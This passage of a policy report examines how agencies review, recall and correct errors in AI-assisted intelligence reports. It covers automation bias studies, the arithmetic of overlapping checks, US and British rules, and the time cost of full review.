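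A reviewer should reject a report if its conclusion depends on an unsupported claim. Suppose the *Corvina* report recommends a boarding because of an unsupported claim about missile parts. Deleting the claim won't fix the report, because nothing left in it justifies a boarding.

### Recalling a report and what people built on it

Some errors will get past any review, so a service needs a way to withdraw a claim after release. The withdrawal notice should quote the false sentence, give the corrected one and list the conclusions that no longer follow. If the notice is only "Report 117 has been revised", readers have to find the change themselves, and most won't look for it.

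The notice has to reach everyone who received the original or anything that drew on it. Each later product then needs its own decision.

| What relied on "missile parts" | What to do |
|---|---|
| The order to send a patrol boat | Telephone the commander before doing anything else |
| A claim that the crane in Tarsk will unload missiles | Keep the intercepted call and withdraw the explanation |
| A claim that the April sale was meant to hide the owner | Keep the register entry and withdraw the motive |
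| A monthly count of suspected weapons shipments | Relabel the dock worker's report and recalculate the total |
| A simulation in which Tarsk protects its missiles | Correct the scenario and discard the runs |

The claim may also reappear if the withdrawn report stays in the store that a retrieval system searches, because a model may later find the report and cite it as new support. Staff should remove it from the search index and any AI agent's memory, but keep an archived copy for investigators.

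People's memories are harder to correct. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Johnson and Seifert had people read about a warehouse fire that an early message linked to paint and gas cylinders in a closet. They later read that the closet had been empty, yet many still used the cylinders to explain the fire. The false detail had less influence when readers also received another explanation. A recall notice should therefore include the best-supported explanation if there is one, for example that pump parts would fit the refinery in Tarsk. If there isn't one, the writer should not invent it.

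Such a review depends on records of how AI was used. According to National Archives guidance reported by FedScoop, federal agencies should keep records of AI use and its results if they rely on them in decisions or official business. Each agency decides when private use for convenience becomes official use, so the boundary is unclear. An analyst who asked a chatbot a quick question might keep no record of it, even though the error could have begun there.

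Directive 505 requires agencies to have a process for responding to inaccurate AI outputs, but it doesn't set out how to recall a finished report. An agency can test its own method by recalling a harmless claim in an exercise and counting the copies that remain a day later.

### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can weaken a review. A reviewer may approve a false claim because the AI stated it fluently, or miss an error because an automated checker didn't flag it.

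The most relevant recent experiments come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Doctors given the flawed advice scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those given the unaltered advice.

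All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The training may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group, but it clearly didn't fully protect the doctors from trusting the AI's errors. The trial compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so part of the 12-point gap comes from losing useful help, and the harm from trusting the errors is probably smaller than 12 points.

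In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved overall performance, but in 7% of cases experts abandoned a correct evaluation after receiving wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

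Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) is the main experiment in national security. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least AI experience were slightly too wary of it, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make some staff trust AI more without making them better at spotting its errors. However, the participants were members of the public, not analysts.

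Hughes and colleagues saw the opposite of automation bias when sixteen senior British officials played through an election security crisis using invented outputs from an AI classifier. The officials examined the AI material much more closely than they usually would other intelligence, and wanted evidence from other sources before taking high-stakes action. One felt unable to decide at all because they knew so little about AI.

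The officials knew that the intelligence came from AI and that researchers were watching them. A clear label might have made recipients of the report on the Chinese ship more cautious too, though one exercise with 16 people is weak evidence for that. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that plants errors in AI-written intelligence reports and counts how many of those errors working analysts catch.

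#### What helped and what didn't

Better AI can make human reviewers less accurate. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI advice of varying quality on job applications. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the applications and assessed them less accurately than recruiters with the poorer AI. If the same happens with intelligence reports, a better model will make fewer errors, but reviewers will be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

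Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested 308 people who answered questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. These results support giving a reviewer the relevant source passage instead of the model's argument for its claim.

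In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think first, for example by having them commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. With 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people liked them less. A service that introduces such a step should expect complaints and check that reviewers aren't typing a meaningless first answer to get past it.

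A review form can also discourage people from reporting errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. When participants had to correct each error they flagged, they became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. Flagging a doubtful claim in an intelligence report should therefore take one click, and someone else should make the correction. People who were sceptical of AI also found errors more reliably than enthusiasts did, so the team member most sceptical of AI may be the best person to review the report.

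### What three checks add up to

Suppose a report passes through three checks that each catch 80% of errors. If the checks fail independently, 0.2³ = 0.8% of errors get past all three.

Now suppose that one error in ten is invisible to all three, perhaps because they all work from the same incomplete file. Each check still catches 80% of errors overall, so it must catch 0.8 / 0.9 ≈ 89% of the visible ones. The share that gets past all three is

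0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.8/0.9)³ ≈ 10.1%

Out of 1,000 errors, about 101 now get through instead of 8.

| Number of checks | Errors missed if checks are independent | Errors missed if one in ten is invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 10.0% |

The agency can't tell whether its checks are independent or share this blind spot by testing each one separately, because each catches 80% of the errors either way. It has to run all the checks on the same set of known errors and count how many get past every check. With two checks and 100 errors, about 4 should get past both if the checks are independent, and about 11 if they share the blind spot.

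When similar models write and check a report, whatever misled the writer may also mislead the checker. The checker could therefore be blind to a much larger share of the writer's own errors than of errors planted to test it. Suppose it cannot detect 10% of the planted errors and catches 89% of the rest, which gives it a test score of 80%. If it cannot detect half of the writer's own errors and still catches 89% of the rest, it catches only 44% of them overall. Agencies should test a checker on mistakes that their own writing model has made.

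A less accurate check can remove more of the remaining errors than a more accurate one if it is a different kind of check. Suppose that, after two similar models have checked the report, a person goes back to the raw sources and catches only half of all errors, including half of those the models can't detect. That reduces the share of errors missed from 11.1% to about 5.6%. A third similar model would reduce it only to 10.1%, and adding more would never bring it below 10%, because they all miss the same 10% of errors.

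A human reviewer provides an independent check only if their mistakes are unrelated to the models'. A reviewer who first sees a page of the checker's green labels may, through automation bias, approve the same errors the checker missed. So the reviewer should form a view before seeing the checker's verdicts.

Reviewers can also rely too much on one another. If three reviewers each check less carefully because they know about the other two, and each catches only 40% of errors, together they miss 0.6³ = 21.6%. One careful reviewer who catches 80% would miss slightly fewer, 20%.

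Two reviewers who work separately can also estimate how many errors they have both missed. Suppose one finds 8 errors, the other finds 6, and 4 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the 8 errors on the first reviewer's list, which suggests that the second reviewer's 6 are about half of the total, or 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. Together they have found 10 different errors, so about 2 remain. The estimate is rough with such small numbers, and it is probably too low because it leaves out errors that neither reviewer could have seen.

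### Rules in the United States and Britain

Besides its rules on labels and responsibility, Directive 505 requires agencies to audit their AI periodically, test it for unexpected changes in performance and keep inputs and outputs traceable as far as practicable. It mostly exempts AI that is free to the public, unmodified and lawfully used, so it may not require an analyst who summarises foreign news with a free chatbot to label the result. The directive covers the intelligence agencies, and it is unclear whether it applied to the analyst in the ship case, who worked for a military command.

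The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds the 2024 memorandum and associated guidance that Directive 505 relies on for impact assessments and risk management. The directive's rules on labels and responsibility probably still apply, because they don't depend on the rescinded memorandum and an undated ODNI list of directives includes 505. The status of its risk rules is less certain.

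President Trump signed the new memorandum on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties and orders testing of AI systems, but has no rule on labelling or reviewing individual reports. A new policy on AI in national security systems was due by 3 September, and standard testing methods were due for internal review by 3 October. It is not publicly clear whether officials met either deadline.

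The United States does not seem to have adopted a new rule on reviewing AI-written intelligence since the disclosure of the ship case in September. A bill that a House committee passed in July would establish a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). Directive 505 already provides for one, so the bill would mainly give the post a basis in law. The CIA's deputy director has said that analysts are experimenting with ways to validate and cite AI-enabled insights, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*.

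British intelligence assessments must meet common standards, which require analysis to be independent, auditable and rigorous, among other things. Hughes and colleagues found in 2024 that the intelligence agencies had detailed AI policies, but that the government had no agreed minimum technical standards for AI systems and no process for accrediting them. In its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025), the government asks departments in general to keep meaningful human control over AI. No public British rule on releasing AI-assisted intelligence seems to have appeared since September 2026, although agencies may have classified rules.

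### Proposals, and whether anyone has tried them

Hughes and colleagues propose a national accreditation programme for AI systems, with each agency approving particular uses. Before major decisions, officials could attend a short expert briefing on the system's limits. Analysts would combine only two technical measures, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, into one confidence rating. A single rating would be convenient, but it would describe the model in general rather than the specific claim a reader needs to assess. Even a model with an excellent record could have written "missile parts" in error.

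McMahon proposes a standing group to study how AI affects analytic standards, and a "pre-mortem", in which people imagine a failure before it happens. One committee would write scenarios in which analysts use AI during a crisis, and another would work out how the AI could contribute to an intelligence failure. The pre-mortem would take few resources to try, and the ship case could be the first scenario.

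The US Air Force has asked for research on the problem. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* asks how to verify that a model's work is objective, politically independent and traceable to its sources. A related notice, *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models*, asks how to feed Air Force datasets into a model without losing information. Neither contains an answer. Traceability is probably the easiest of the three qualities to measure, since reviewers can count how many citations support the claims they are attached to. Researchers could test political independence by swapping the names of countries or parties in otherwise identical files and checking whether the judgement changes. Objectivity is harder to measure because expert graders may share the model's assumptions.

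IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, has a programme called REASON for software that would comment on an analyst's draft, much as a grammar checker comments on prose. It would point out further evidence and weaknesses in the reasoning, and IARPA intends the analyst to remain the author. This could help with omissions, which other checks often miss, but results from any trials with working analysts don't seem to be public.

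Unlike most of these proposals, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Princeton University senior thesis, tests its design principles for intelligence systems in a platform built for the purpose, which monitors posts on X and analyses world events in real time. The results showed that design affects output quality, but the system was weak at handling adversarial content and producing analysis. Both weaknesses matter a great deal in intelligence, where some sources set out to deceive.

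In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) recommends that humans verify lethal actions, that reports record where AI choices worked or failed, and that independent boards investigate every AI-related failure.

| Proposal | What it would check | Who would do it | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Whether a system is good enough for a particular use | An accreditation programme, agencies and analysts | Officials discussed AI intelligence in one exercise, but accreditation is untested |
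| McMahon | Whether analysts can explain their judgements, and how AI could cause a failure | Analysts, a working group and two committees | No |
| Air University | Objectivity, political independence and traceability | Not specified | No, it is a research question |
| REASON | Missing evidence and weak reasoning in a draft | Software, with the analyst deciding | In development, with no public trial results apparent |
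| *Trust but Verify* | Whether design principles improve a system | Developers | Yes, in its own system, with mixed results |
| Mackiewicz | Lethal decisions and the causes of AI failures | Commanders and independent boards | No |

None of these proposals includes a measurement of how many false claims it would keep out of finished reports. An agency could start with McMahon's pre-mortem and a trial of REASON-style comments on old drafts with known errors, since neither would delay current work.

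### Does full review cancel the time saved?

Agencies adopt AI largely to save time, and Hughes and colleagues accept that checking its output by hand could use up the time saved. There may also be fewer people to do the checking. Buyouts and early retirements have reduced the number of experienced American analysts, according to Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis*. Extra checks also raise more false alarms. If three checks each independently flag 5% of correct claims, together they flag about 14%. In a report with 40 correct claims, someone would have to look again at nearly six of them instead of two.

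Review can use up much of the time that AI saves, especially on short reports. Suppose AI cuts the work on a 40-claim report from five hours to one, and each claim takes three minutes to check. Checking all 40 would take two hours, or half the time saved. Checking only the six claims on which the conclusion depends and a random ten of the others would take 48 minutes. The Pentagon's spot-report agent saves about 18 minutes a report, so checking six claims at the same rate would use nearly all of that.

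Better citations can shorten the three minutes. If the draft links each claim to the exact words that support it, a reviewer can check many claims in seconds. But this won't speed up the search for omissions, because a missing fact has no citation.

An organization also has to weigh the time a review takes against the harm an error could do. Suppose one report in 50 contains a serious error, and a two-hour review catches 80% of these. Reviewers then spend 125 hours, over 62.5 reports, for each serious error they catch. That is worthwhile if the error could put armed personnel aboard another country's ship, but hard to justify for a digest of port news.

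AI can be worth using even when it saves no time. Hughes and colleagues argue that analysts who don't use it may miss patterns in material too voluminous for any team to read. A fully reviewed report that took as long as one written without AI could still be better if AI found a relevant intercept among thousands.

For some reports, an error could start a fight and checking the draft takes as long as writing it. An analyst may as well write those reports personally and use AI only to search for sources.
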